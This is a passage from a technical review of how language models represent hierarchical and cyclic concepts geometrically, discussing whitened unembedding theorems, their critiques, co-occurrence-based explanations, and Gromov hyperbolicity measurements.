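The last step of the proof uses the assumed property of the inner product, and a short calculation shows how this produces a right angle when whitening supplies that inner product. In whitened coordinates, the dot product of two vectors equals the average, over the vocabulary, of the product of the scores they give each token (apart from a small correction for the choice of origin). Suppose 1% of tokens are animals and 0.25% are mammals. The vector for "animal" gives a score of ‖c‖² to 1% of tokens and zero to the rest, so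 ‖c‖² = 0.01 × ‖c‖⁴, which makes its squared length 100. By the same reasoning, "mammal" has squared length 400. Only mammal tokens get a nonzero score from both vectors, so the dot product is 0.0025 × 100 × 400 = 100. This equals the squared length of "animal", so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to "animal". The calculation requires only that one set contains the other and that the model's vectors really do score tokens this cleanly.

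Park and colleagues also represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as the polytope whose corners are the vectors of its members. If the model can set the probabilities of the values freely, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Three vectors on one line would not allow this freedom, because moving along the line to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds of "mammal" relative to "bird".

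### The tests on Gemma and Llama

Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues took every WordNet synset with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, counting the words of all its descendants, which gave them 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups:

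e = Σ†m / ‖Σ†m‖, c = (e · m) e.

Here m is the average of the concept's whitened unembedding vectors, Σ is their covariance, and Σ† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the concept's words lie far from zero but close to one another. The plain average m also points in roughly the right direction, but the words are more spread out along it.

In the most important test, Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and scored the other 30%, dividing by ‖c‖² so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeated the procedure, and the held-out scores dropped to about 0. Gemma's verbs and Llama-3-8B's nouns gave similar results.

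The predicted right angles also appeared. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was close to 0. (A cosine is 0 at a right angle and 1 when two vectors point the same way.) The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors but did not whiten them, so the finding is specific to Gemma in whitened coordinates.

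They also reported an intervention. They added a parent contrast, scaled to length 1, to the activation and measured the average change in log odds, with its standard deviation over pairs of tokens:

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Child contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
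| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. At the last layer, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors, whatever text the model has read. The table therefore reflects only the geometry of the unembedding vectors, and the concept vectors were fitted to all the words, including the words being tested. The averages for the child contrasts are close to zero, but the definition requires every pair to stay unchanged. A standard deviation of 1.2 means that the odds for a typical pair shift by a factor of about three in either direction. In whitened coordinates, a random direction would produce a standard deviation of about √2, or 1.4, so "plant to animal" shifts the odds between individual mammals and reptiles almost as much as a random vector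 would.

### The objection from nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the original code on categories that should not have produced the same geometry. One set had five groups of about a hundred unrelated objects each, with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" in the same group. The plots showed the same right angles as for animals, and the nonsense groups also formed neat simplices. The animal categories still formed neat simplices when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

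Golechha and colleagues also tested emotions. They expected words for joy to have negative scores on the vector for sadness, because the two are opposites, but the scores clustered around zero. They argue that coordinates in which opposites look unrelated are a poor tool for studying concepts and would make it impossible to steer a model in both directions. This part of the critique seems weaker. Under the theorem on magnitudes, every word that does not belong to a concept should score zero on it, and "bliss" does not belong to sadness any more than "car" does. Someone who wants to steer between sadness and joy would use the difference between the two vectors, which works in both directions.

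To explain the results for random categories, they describe a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Leaving aside the centring step, whitening can make six vectors in six dimensions exactly perpendicular, whatever they were before. Golechha and colleagues then invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and the others are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". With lengths set by Park and colleagues' rule, the concept vectors are:

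| Concept | Tokens | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| blegg | a, b, c | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) |
| rube | d, e, f | (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| lant | a | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| nant | b | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| blip | c | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

The dot product of "blegg" with both "lant" and itself is ⅓, so "blegg" is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant". The contrast between "lant" and "nant" is perpendicular to "blegg" and to the contrast between "blegg" and "rube". The theorem holds exactly for this meaningless hierarchy, and it would hold for any other consistent way of sorting the six letters.

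Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Simplices are just as easy to get, since any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. And with 2,048 dimensions and a hundred words per group, an estimator can find a direction on which all those words score alike.

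High dimension alone does not explain every part of the theorem. It makes contrasts between unrelated concepts perpendicular to one another, but it does not make a parent perpendicular to the step to its child. If "mammal" and "animal" were unrelated vectors of equal length, that step would be "mammal" minus "animal", and its cosine with "animal" would be about −0.71. When Park and colleagues substituted a randomly chosen concept for the true parent as a control, the cosines also moved far from zero. In the nonsense experiments, the right angle comes from set inclusion, because the words of each nonsense group are also among the words used to estimate the vector for all the groups together. A reader made this point in a comment under the critique, asking why anyone would have expected the plot to look different.

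Park and colleagues had noticed the same effect. When all words were included, the shuffled unembedding vectors produced right angles as clean as the real ones, and an appendix derives this from set inclusion with an argument much like the six-token example. The critics are therefore right that the plots and simplices are not evidence that Gemma encodes a hierarchy. Their warning also applies to later work that relies on whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how concepts in different languages affect one another, treats whitened inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. We should expect most pairs to have values near zero, so departures from zero are more informative.

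### What survives the objection

The experiments that Golechha and colleagues describe do not undermine the held-out scores, because they repeat the plots without testing held-out words. In 2,048 dimensions, a direction can fit any hundred training words, but new members of a nonsense group will not score highly on it, because nothing connects them to the training words. The shuffled control confirms this.

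One remaining weakness is that the word lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and the paper does not mention keeping the forms of a word together when it splits the lists. If "dog" is a training word and "Dogs" a test word, some of the success could come from forms of the same word having similar vectors. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) accepts the critique but offers some reassurance that the categories themselves are real. Ma and Wolfinger trained linear probes to separate animal words from plant words using whitened unembedding vectors. The error rate was 12% in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 9% in Gemma-2-2B, and it rose to about 50% when they mixed the two lists at random.

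Park and colleagues also tested the right angles by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all the words in the child's sample. The cosines for the real unembedding vectors stayed near 0 because the omitted words resemble the included ones. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, close to the −0.21 expected for random vectors when a child has 40% of its parent's words. This test therefore repeats the held-out result in another form and doesn't provide independent confirmation.

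The similarity between siblings is a better sign of hierarchy. In Gemma, the vectors for concepts that share a parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", point in somewhat similar directions, and a map of all the cosines resembles a map of distances in WordNet. After shuffling, parents and children still have similar vectors because of set inclusion, but siblings are nearly perpendicular.

The theorem doesn't imply that sibling vectors are similar, although Park and colleagues present this similarity as a prediction of their theory because both vectors contain the vector for "animal". "Lant" and "nant" are both bleggs, and their vectors satisfy the theorem exactly but are perpendicular. In the calculation with 1% animals, the dot product of "mammal" and "bird" is also zero, because no token gets a nonzero score from both. A positive similarity in Gemma means that bird words score above zero on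 the "mammal" vector, which is impossible under the theorem on magnitudes. So the evidence that most clearly distinguishes Gemma from a random model is a departure from the ideal case. A natural explanation is that words for related things appear in similar contexts, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that such statistics also produce the approximate right angles.

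All these results concern the last layer and concepts that single tokens can express. Park and colleagues leave open the geometry of earlier layers. Golechha and colleagues add that the definitions do not obviously cover traits such as truthfulness or sycophancy, which no list of words picks out. A list of words can also fit more than one concept, since "king" and "queen" can refer to chess pieces and playing cards as well as people.

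*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* recovers the parent of a name by choosing the candidate whose concept vector has the largest dot product with the model's internal activations. It does this for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models. This supports the claim that parents can be recovered linearly before the model's final step. That claim is weaker than the one about right angles, but it covers more of what interpretability researchers study.

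### A tree in flat space

The pattern in the theorem is the same as in the flat embedding that reproduces a tree through squared distances. The two match exactly along a single line of descent, such as from "animal" through "mammal" to "dog".

The tree embedding also requires the steps from a parent to its different children to be perpendicular to one another, which Park and colleagues do not prove. Suppose that birds, like mammals, make up 0.25% of the vocabulary. In the ideal case, the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and to "bird" each have squared length 300, so the tree embedding would put the two children at a squared distance of 600. But the dot product of "mammal" and "bird" is zero in this case, which makes their squared distance 800. If the dot product were 100, the squared distance would be 600. The positive similarity between siblings in Gemma therefore moves its geometry closer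 to that of a tree.

Nothing here requires curvature, since whitening is a linear map and leaves flat space flat. Park and colleagues mention earlier work connecting hierarchies with hyperbolic geometry and say they do not find such a connection in language models. But their experiments do not look for one, and cannot rule out curvature under a metric that varies from point to point, such as the Fisher metric. The experiments are evidence that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect a hierarchy and that flat space is enough to describe it.

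### Hierarchies from attributes and regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes hierarchy without relying on right angles. It defines concepts by their attributes instead of their members. An attribute such as "can fly" has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ, so each attribute cuts the space in two. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. For example, "bird" might be the overlap of "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly". Adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region for "bird of prey", which lies inside the region for "bird", as the hierarchy requires.

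The result is a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them (their join) and a most general concept below them (their meet). Unlike a tree, a lattice can place "mother" under both "woman" and "parent". The account also depends less on how distances and angles are measured, because a reversible linear map leaves each object on the same side of each boundary.

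Xiong proves that attributes with thresholds always generate a complete lattice. The proof applies a standard result about tables of objects and attributes, which holds even for a table filled in at random. The theorem is therefore not evidence about language models, and the case again depends on measurements.

For these, Xiong used five parts of WordNet and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Xiong used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate the attributes and label which objects had them. Each object's vector was the average last-layer activation over the tokens of its names, so multi-word names such as "German shepherd" could be included. Linear boundaries recovered the attributes of animals with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses) of 82 to 83%, compared with 45% for a random baseline. For events, the scores were 70 to 72%.

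Recovering the hierarchy itself was harder. To judge whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong measured how strongly A shows B's prominent attributes. The best F1 score was 77%, for animals in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 47% for random scoring and 67% for a simpler method based on averages. For plants in Mistral-7B, the averaging method scored 61% and the attribute method 57%, although Xiong reports that the attribute method beats both baselines throughout.

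The examples of joins look reasonable, with "predator", "animal" and "canine" among the top candidates for "dog" and "wolf". The meets are less convincing. For the same pair they include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", none of which is a wolf, so the operation seems to return words similar to "dog" rather than things that are both dogs and wolves.

Ma and Wolfinger do without attribute lists. They divide the space of last activations into cells, one for each token, so that an activation lies in the cell of the token that the model considers most likely. The cells have flat sides and form what geometers call a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, in which each cell has a centre and a weight. For a model whose final layer adds no constant to the scores, as is usual, the centre for token y is u(y)/2 and the weight is ‖u(y)‖²/4. Ma and Wolfinger say that "animal" dominates "dog" if its weight exceeds the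 weight of "dog" by more than the squared distance between their centres. Multiplying this out turns their score into

½ u(dog) · (u(animal) − u(dog)).

This score has the same form as the product that Park and colleagues set to zero, but it uses raw unembedding vectors and puts the more specific word in the parent's place. Ma and Wolfinger state a theorem that a positive score means the cell for "animal" contains the cell for "dog", which cannot be literally true because the cells are defined not to overlap. A positive score does require "animal" to have the longer vector, so the method ranks words partly by vector length.

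Subtracting the average score against random tokens gave 73% accuracy in identifying members of the animal category in Phi-2 and 92% in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Xiong's method reached 56% and 46% on the same tests. For words about cognition in Pythia-70M, the accuracy was 45%, lower than a random baseline. The lengths of unembedding vectors may therefore carry some information about generality, at least for concrete nouns. However, whitening changes those lengths, and these tests don't measure whether the space is curved.

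## How word statistics alone produce trees and circles

Counts of how often words appear near each other are enough to produce much of the geometry that Park and colleagues found. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart observe that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text, and from this they derive a tree-like arrangement of word vectors. A similar argument about calendar months gives a circle. Both arguments analyse the same kind of matrix, and neither needs a curved space.

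### From word counts to word vectors

Let P(i) be the probability that a word picked from a large text is word i, and P(i, j) the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words fell at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from chance:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

The entry is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice that often. It never exceeds 2.

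Word2vec, a word-embedding method from 2013, learns only from counts of this kind. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its training objective and solved the result exactly. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors match the corresponding entry of M as closely as the number of dimensions allows, and the best match comes from the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that comes back unchanged except for a constant factor when M multiplies it. The factor is its eigenvalue. Coordinate k of the vector for word i is

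wₖ(i) = √λₖ · vₖ(i),

where vₖ is the eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue, λₖ. Training learns these eigenvectors roughly one at a time, largest eigenvalue first, until it runs out of dimensions. On Wikipedia, the simplified method produced vectors very similar to those of word2vec itself.

### Why the eigenvectors follow the branches

Nava and Wyart assume that M(i, j) depends only on the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet tree, so that M(i, j) = f(d), and that f is positive and falls as d grows. Averages from English Wikipedia fit the curve

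f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d).

Under this curve, a word and its direct hypernym co-occur about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio is 1.2 for siblings and barely above 1 for words four steps apart.

The organism tree from earlier, with its seven concepts, shows what follows. Give "flower" the value +1, "tree" the value −1 and every other concept 0. "Flower" and "tree" are equally far from each of the other five concepts, so when M multiplies this list their contributions cancel everywhere else. At "flower" the result is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and at "tree" it is −1.80. The list has come back multiplied by 1.80, so it is an eigenvector. The same reasoning applies to "bird" and "fish", and to the whole plant branch against the whole animal branch. These are the four leading eigenvectors that the fitted curve gives:

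| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The top row varies only with depth. After it comes the division between plants and animals, and then the finer divisions within each.

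Theorem 1 extends this to a binary tree of any depth L in which every branch is complete. Write φ(ℓ) for the pattern that is constant on level ℓ and zero elsewhere. For a node u with h levels below it, write ψ(u, r) for the pattern on u's descendants r levels down that is positive on one side of u, negative on the other and zero everywhere else. The eigenvectors of M can then all take one of these forms:

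v = c₀φ(0) + c₁φ(1) + … + c_L φ(L), or
v = a₁ψ(u, 1) + a₂ψ(u, 2) + … + a_h ψ(u, h).

Each eigenvector therefore either varies with depth alone or contrasts the two branches under a single node.

Theorem 2 puts them in order. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern with only positive entries. If λ(h) is the largest eigenvalue among the contrasts at a node with h levels below it, then

λ(L) ≥ λ(L − 1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1),

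so broad divisions come before fine ones. In each of these leading contrasts the coefficients a₁ to a_h are all positive, which puts an entire branch on the same side. The ordering holds because the calculation for a small subtree uses a matrix that is one corner of the matrix for a larger subtree. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

Other patterns can fall in between. In the organism tree, another depth pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.73, close enough to the finer divisions' 1.80 that a little noise in the counts could mix the two.

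The resulting space is flat, but it does not reproduce tree distances the way the embedding with perpendicular edges does. With every dimension kept, the squared distance between two words is 2f(0) − 2f(d), which is 2.79 at one step, 3.60 at two, 3.84 at three and 3.91 at four. Words farther apart in the tree are also farther apart in the space, but beyond the first step the distances are almost equal. The hierarchy is much easier to see in the leading eigenvectors than in the distances.

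### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that each had one clear WordNet sense and were a single token in Gemma-2B. They turned WordNet into a strict tree by giving each synset only one parent. They then sampled complete binary subtrees of depth 3, each containing 15 words. Only 21 starting words had enough suitable descendants, and each supplied up to 5,000 subtrees.

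For every subtree they compared the eigenvectors that f(d) predicts with those of the actual dot products between word vectors. Individual eigenvectors make a poor comparison, because any mixture of two patterns with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. The test instead measures how far the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors overlap:

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖².

Here Uₖ and Vₖ contain the actual and predicted eigenvectors, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for random spaces.

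Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors overlapped with the prediction substantially more than they did when the vectors were randomly reassigned to words. The overlap was also higher than in a stricter control that kept each subtree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. This control matters because any group of related words tends to share an all-positive leading pattern, whether or not it forms a tree. Gemma's result did not depend on whitening, which removes one worry about the earlier evidence. Using subtrees of depth 2 raised the number of usable starting words to 144, and most of them still showed more overlap than the stricter control.

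The Gemma result is more informative than the word2vec result. Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from M, so that comparison mainly checks whether real counts follow the assumed pattern closely enough, whereas nothing in Gemma's training refers to M or to WordNet. But subtrees with the same starting word share many of their members, so the thousands of subtrees amount to far fewer independent tests. The agreement was also much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are closer to what most probes and steering methods use.

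### The right angles without a language model

The same theory approximately reproduces the right angles between a parent concept and the step to its child. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from only the fitted curve and the WordNet tree. They then estimated concept vectors by Park and colleagues' method, using a separate sample of words for each concept. The cosines between parents and steps clustered near zero, as they do in Gemma, and moved well away from zero when a random concept replaced the true parent. Even without noise, the cosines for true parents are not exactly zero.

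The curve also explains why sibling concepts in Gemma are similar, which the theorem does not predict. Since f(2) is positive, words on neighbouring branches should have positive dot products.

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from the requirements of steering, but Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern needs no mechanism specific to hierarchy, since a curve with two parameters produces it. The evidence supports this for unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments show that word statistics are sufficient to produce the pattern, but do not rule out other contributions to it in Gemma. Testing for those would require changing the statistics of the training text and seeing whether the geometry changes with them.

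### From trees to circles

Months have no hierarchy, but their co-occurrence still follows a pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mostly on the interval between them. By this measure, January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Moving every month forward by the same amount therefore leaves M almost unchanged.

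The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Number the months m from 0 to 11 and let C(d) be the entry for months d apart. If M multiplies a wave that completes k cycles in a year, the result at month m is

Σⱼ C(m − j) cos(2πkj/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] · cos(2πkm/12).

The result is the same wave multiplied by the bracket, so the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows, so the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. The first two coordinates of month m are therefore proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which places the months on a circle. The next wave completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

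The circle is the first in a series that makes up the full shape. When co-occurrence decays exponentially and the points are closely spaced, like the 365 dates of the year, the k-th circle has a radius proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²k²), where a larger σ means slower decay. The second circle's radius is therefore always at least half the first's. A plot of the first two coordinates looks like a clean ring but shows at most 61% of the variance.

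Historical years do not wrap around, so their vectors form an open, rippled curve. The coordinates are waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of slow waves approximates a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years break the rule that only the interval between years matters.

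Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval alone explained 87% of the variation in the months' entries of M. The predicted positions matched the word vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the names.

Karkada and colleagues also found the loop of months and the open curve of years in activations from Gemma-2-2B. One deviation was that 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations, because the model splits years into single digits.

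Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a circle in the right order even without information about which months appear together. They set every entry of M between two months to zero, as though months co-occurred only by chance, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They attribute the circle to other seasonal words, such as "ski", which is associated with December, and "beach", which is associated with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The geometry of a small family of words can therefore depend on the whole vocabulary, so deleting a few informative sentences from the training text would probably not remove it. Nava and Wyart do not report an equivalent test for hierarchies.

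### Symmetry as the common argument

The arguments for trees and for circles both begin with a way of rearranging words that leaves M unchanged. The eigenvectors then have to respect that symmetry:

| Words | Rearrangement that leaves M unchanged | Leading eigenvectors | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular taxonomy | Swap two sibling branches | Contrasts between branches, broad before fine | Nested divisions |
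| Months | Shift every month by the same interval | Waves, slow before fast | Closed loop |
| Words with yes-or-no attributes, each value equally common | Reverse one attribute in every word | One contrast for each attribute | Parallelograms |

The last row comes from *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that attributes such as male or female and royal or common independently affect which words appear near a given word. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is then a sum with one term for each attribute. Word vectors built from it are sums too, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly in the idealised model.

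The connection between trees and rings predates these papers. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived contrasts between branches from tree-structured data and waves from ring-structured data, though they studied supervised learning rather than text. Storan and colleagues generalise the argument to other symmetries. It yields the circle of fifths for the chords in Bach's chorales, and a sphere with finer patterns on it for stars and constellations. They caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

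All these shapes sit in flat space. The month circle has only extrinsic curvature, and the taxonomy needs no curvature. The word-statistics account therefore explains both hierarchy and curved features, but gives no reason to expect hyperbolic distances.

Word statistics do not fully determine the angles either. Standard word2vec trains two vectors for each word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is context. As with queries and keys in attention, applying a linear map to one set of vectors and a compensating map to the other can change the angles within each set without changing any dot product between the two sets. Karkada and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming a particular random starting point for training. The roundness of the circle and the right angles in the tree therefore depend on that starting point as well as on the text.

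### Irregular trees, ambiguous words and transformers

Real taxonomies are much less regular than the theorems require. Swapping two sibling branches leaves a complete binary tree unchanged, but in WordNet one sibling may have hundreds of descendants and the other none. The theory also holds exactly for trees with more than two children per node, as long as all nodes on a level have the same number of children. Nava and Wyart treat it as an approximation for less regular trees, and they tested the theory only on regular subtrees of up to 15 words. The real M also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Dot products within a single set of vectors cannot reproduce the negative ones, so the theory describes only the positive part of the matrix. Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence still declines with tree distance in that part.

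Ambiguous words are harder to explain. Nava and Wyart excluded them. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they computed the axes for their month plots, because its use as a verb pulls its word2vec vector off the circle. In Gemma-2-2B, "May" on its own stays out of place through all the layers. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors cannot describe.

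No one has yet derived these shapes from the training of a full transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes partial progress by showing how concepts can emerge as principal components of the training statistics when a model learns to predict the next token. But it uses a simplified model related to two-layer linear networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. A transformer has many nonlinear layers, and its activations depend on both which words occur together and their order.

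## Measuring how tree-like activation distances are

Word statistics give no reason to expect hyperbolic distances inside a language model, but a trained model could have them anyway. Researchers usually check with Mikhael Gromov's four-point measure, which requires only the distances between points, without a reference tree or labels. Papers that apply it to language models report very tree-like token vectors and large changes from layer to layer. However, the most extensive set of measurements contains values that its own formula cannot produce, and points with no hierarchy would score as tree-like as the token vectors do.

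### The four-point measure

Take four points w, x, y and z, and write wx for the distance between w and x. The points can form two pairs in three ways, which gives three sums:

wx + yz, wy + xz, wz + xy.

Call the largest sum S and the second largest M. The four-point value δ is half the gap between them. Dividing it by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points in the whole set, gives relative hyperbolicity:

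δ_rel = (S − M) / (2 × diameter).

Some papers leave out the halving, so their scores are twice as large.

In a tree, S and M are always equal. Suppose w and x hang from one end of a branch, and y and z from the other. The sums wy + xz and wz + xy both include that branch twice and are equal, while wx + yz doesn't include it and is smaller. *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) cites the theorem that a finite set of distances comes from a tree exactly when the two largest sums are equal for every four points.

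A flat square fails the test. If its sides have length 1, its diagonals have length √2, so the sums are 2.83, 2 and 2. Half the gap between the two largest sums is δ = 0.41, and dividing δ by the diameter, √2, gives a relative score of 0.293. A larger square has a larger δ but the same relative score.

By contrast, Dragomir and Nicas (2019) note in *The Quasi-hyperbolicity Constant of a Metric Space* that δ never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, in the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1. The relative score of a set of points there therefore falls towards zero as the set's diameter grows. Small regions of hyperbolic space are almost flat, so a small square there scores nearly 0.293. Neither a high score nor a low one is enough to show whether the points lie in hyperbolic space.

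Gromov's definition takes the largest δ over all sets of four points. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, consider this too pessimistic for finite data, because a few bad quadruples can make δ large even when the overall fit is good, and they study averages instead. *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (2019) introduced the average version and showed that a small average also implies an approximate fit to a tree. The choice affects any comparison of δ, because the largest of several thousand values can be several times the average.

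### Low scores for token embeddings

Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured how tree-like token embeddings are. These are the fixed vectors that a model's first layer takes as input. They treated each prompt's tokens as a set of points, used Euclidean distances between them, and averaged the scores over prompts from four collections of arithmetic problems. On the doubled scale, the averages ranged from 0.06 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. For comparison, they list 0 for a tree, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that the embedding space has "a strong tree-like structure".

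In their survey, Patil and colleagues repeat these scores as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models. They also define δ with the halving but quote the doubled scores without comment.

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), also measured activations from the last layer. These were consistently less tree-like, at 0.23 to 0.34 on the doubled scale, and the group suggested that processing partly destroys structure present at the input. The later paper reports similar last-layer values for Gemma-7B and lower values of 0.16 to 0.17 for the newer Gemma3-4B.

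Yang and colleagues support their reading with a second observation, about vector length. In a hyperbolic embedding, general concepts tend to lie near the centre and specific ones further out. Their results for token embeddings seem to follow the same order:

| Words | Average count in the data | Average length, LLaMA3-8B | Average length, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | about 5,000 | 0.353 | 1.027 |
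| how, much, many, time, cost | about 2,700 | 0.456 | 1.429 |
| animal, fruit, number, color, size | about 300 | 0.499 | 1.494 |
| dog, apple, purple, small and others | about 100 to 140 | 0.569 | 1.501 |

Most of this pattern has little to do with hierarchy in the sense of inclusion. The largest step in each model separates function words such as "to" from the rest, and function words are not broader categories that include the other words. The relevant comparison is between words like "animal" and words like "dog", and in LLaMA-13B these two groups differ by only 0.5%.

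Frequency also falls from row to row, so it could explain the lengths without any hierarchy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier research found shorter vectors for frequent tokens, and relates the geometry of these tokens to how often training updates them. A better test would use pairs in which the general word is the rarer one, such as "mammal" and "dog", because frequency and generality then make opposite predictions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their link between frequency and length is only a correlation, and that a power law in word frequencies, which they offer as further support, does not establish a hierarchy.

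### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different Yang and a different group, reports by far the largest set of measurements. It covers ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each. Its 2,748 prompts come from four datasets: MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The models have 298 layers in total, counting the embedding layers, and one measurement for each prompt at each layer makes 818,904.

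For each measurement, the group sampled 2,000 quadruples from the activations of the prompt's tokens. The paper's formula halves the gap between the two largest sums and divides by the diameter, with Euclidean distances. The medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base show the main result:

| Dataset | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
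| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

Scores rose to a plateau just below 1 in the middle layers. The final layer scored lower than the middle layers for every combination of model and dataset. The group suggests that the middle layers represent many incompatible relations at once, and that the final layers compress them into a simpler form for predicting the next token.

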